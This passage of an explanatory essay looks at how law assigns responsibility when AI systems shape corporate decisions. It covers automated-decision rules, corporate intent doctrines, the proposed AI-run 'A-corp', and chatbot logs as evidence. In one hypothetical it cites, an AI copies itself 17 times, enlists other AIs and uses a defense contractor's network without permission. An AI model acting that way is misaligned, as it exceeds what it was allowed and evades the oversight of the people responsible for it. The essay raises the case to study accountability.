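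Colorado also has a procedural test for when someone asks a human to reconsider a decision. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output (Holland & Knight, 2026). An officer who nearly always follows the score might have trouble showing that they did this without written reasons. Developers and users of the software must also keep records of their compliance for at least three years, according to a Colorado General Assembly (2026) fiscal note, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs.

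None of these laws would normally apply to the supermarket's switch to premium food, because the switch isn't a decision about a particular person. Shoppers who can no longer buy cheap pasta sauce there can't demand an explanation of the chatbot's role. The laws could apply if the chain used the same chatbot to choose which store managers to dismiss.

Company law places some limits on who can make strategic decisions. In Delaware, for instance, directors must be natural persons, so a company there couldn't give an AI a board seat like SKAI's. But the rule doesn't stop a human director from voting for whatever a chatbot recommends.

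### Finding a company's intention

A company's goals matter more to a court when the law requires proof of intent. Under a doctrine called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employee's state of mind can count as the company's. If a supermarket's head of pricing agrees with a rival to raise prices, the supermarket has agreed to it too.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has called this doctrine an "antiquated gimmick". According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, two of his complaints are that a company can be guilty because of a few rogue employees and that it can escape liability because no single employee had the necessary intention.

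Courts have sometimes dealt with the second problem by combining what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly used several checks at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew, and the appeals court approved.

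This collective knowledge doctrine works less well for intentions. If one employee knows what a rival charges and another knows what the supermarket charges, the law may treat the supermarket as knowing both prices, but that doesn't mean anyone intends to match them. Suppose the managers of two chains each tell their pricing software to maximize profit, and the programs settle on the same high prices. No employee agreed to anything, so there is no intention to attribute to either company under respondeat superior, and combining the employees' knowledge doesn't create one.

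### Algorithms as part of the corporate mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) argues that the law should sometimes treat companies as if they "intend" the decisions their automated systems reach. He draws on the extended mind thesis, the philosophical view that a person's mind can include things that help them think, such as a calculator. In an article for Oxford Law Blogs, he writes that if a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, the law should treat it as having the same mental states as a company whose employees behave the same way. For the two chains, a court would consider what it would infer if human managers had watched each other's prices and kept matching them for a year.

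Diamantis accepts that a court can apply the existing doctrine when an employee deliberately designs an algorithm to break the law, but he thinks such employees will usually not exist. Finding a careless programmer often isn't enough, because many important corporate offenses require purpose or knowledge. Algorithms that learn can also cause harm that nobody foresaw, even if everyone involved was careful. He warns that if companies are liable for what employees do but not for what algorithms do, they will have a reason to automate before the technology is safe.

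His reply deals well with the programmer but leaves a harder problem, since the same behavior can fit many different aims. Diamantis pointed out in earlier work that courts already infer people's intentions from their actions and the circumstances. But those inferences rely on assumptions about people. A manager who deletes an incriminating file probably knows that it is incriminating, whereas a program may delete the same file because it is old. Treating the two alike could therefore lead a court to attribute to the company an intention that no person or program had.

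Diamantis has also proposed a "Labor Model", which, according to NYU Journal of Law & Business, treats an algorithm like an employee when the company substantially controls and benefits from it. The supermarket benefits from its chatbot and writes the prompts, but another company trains the model, so it is unclear whether the supermarket has enough control. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) builds on the idea of extended cognition to propose formal measures of what a company knows.

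These proposals could help a court decide who should answer for a harmful goal, but they wouldn't help an auditor find where the goal came from. If everything the chatbot recommends and the chain carries out counts as the chain's own intention, a court no longer needs to separate the founder's aims from the chatbot's.

### Companies run by AI agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose making AI agents more visible to the law. They imagine an AI offering to speed up someone's internet connection. When the person agrees, the AI creates 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' AIs, and the group ends up using a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which of them authorized the connection.

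Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification links each AI's actions to a human who can answer for them. "Thick" identification picks out individual AI agents with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can punish the right one. They think the law needs both, because today's AIs already pursue goals that are not identical to those of their creators or users.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a corporation that people own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate linking the action to the A-corp and its human owners. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited powers to other AIs. Since an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, Arbel and colleagues expect the manager to share control only with AIs that have the same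 goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would behave like single agents and respond to fines.

The certificate would solve the thin problem fairly directly, but the solution to the thick problem is a prediction about how AIs would behave under competition. Even if that prediction is correct, a certificate shows who authorized an action, not who supplied its aim. The supermarket's chatbot would also need no certificate for its part in the premium range, because it only gives advice and the board would still sign the contracts.

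### Chatbot conversations in court

In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, including chatbot conversations. An important exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Sidley explains that the Krafton chief executive's exchanges with ChatGPT were not privileged because he hadn't obtained the advice through a lawyer.

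Two other rulings from 2026 reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York found no protection for material that a criminal defendant had prepared with Claude on his own initiative. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff who had no lawyer, under a separate rule for work done to prepare for a lawsuit. Neither kind of protection is likely to cover ordinary planning, because the supermarket's executives are not seeking a lawyer's advice or preparing for a lawsuit when they ask a chatbot what the chain should aim for.

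This gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. The supermarket could set its chats to delete after 30 days, which is generally legal until the company has reason to expect a lawsuit. It could also send sensitive questions through its lawyers, although this doesn't make business advice privileged. Either policy could leave an auditor without the prompts needed for a replay. Lawmakers could protect logs that companies keep for voluntary audits, but protection broad enough to reassure executives might also have hidden the Krafton chief executive's plans from the people he was trying to avoid paying.

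### Causes, procedures and goals

The tests for automated decisions require quite different evidence, so the lender could pass one and fail another.

| Test | What it is about | Evidence that would help settle the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Mainly cause | How often low scores lead to refusal |
| Colorado's "materially influence" | Cause | How officers decide without the score |
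| UK's "meaningful human involvement" | Procedure | What officers read and could change in each case |
| California's "human involvement" | Procedure | Officers' training, analysis and authority |
| AI Act Article 86 | Explanation of the AI's role | The lender's account, checked against its records |

An officer can follow a good procedure, reading every page of an application, and still let the score determine how she interprets it. Conversely, officers who barely look at the files may approve the same people they would have approved after careful study. An auditor could use the records that the UK and California tests encourage, but would still need a comparison like the one for Colorado to measure the score's influence.

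None of the five tests covers who set the lender's goal. The score may predict which customers will repay or which will be most profitable, and a person or a machine chose between those aims before any customer applied. The ICO's guidance touches on this in discussing a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The software that rejects a card only applies a rule, so a person made the decision. But the guidance doesn't cover where that person got the rule, which could have come from a chatbot.

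The law on corporate intention deals with aims more directly, but the test is generally whether someone held the aim, not where they got it. A director who sincerely adopts a goal from a chatbot has the intention the law requires.
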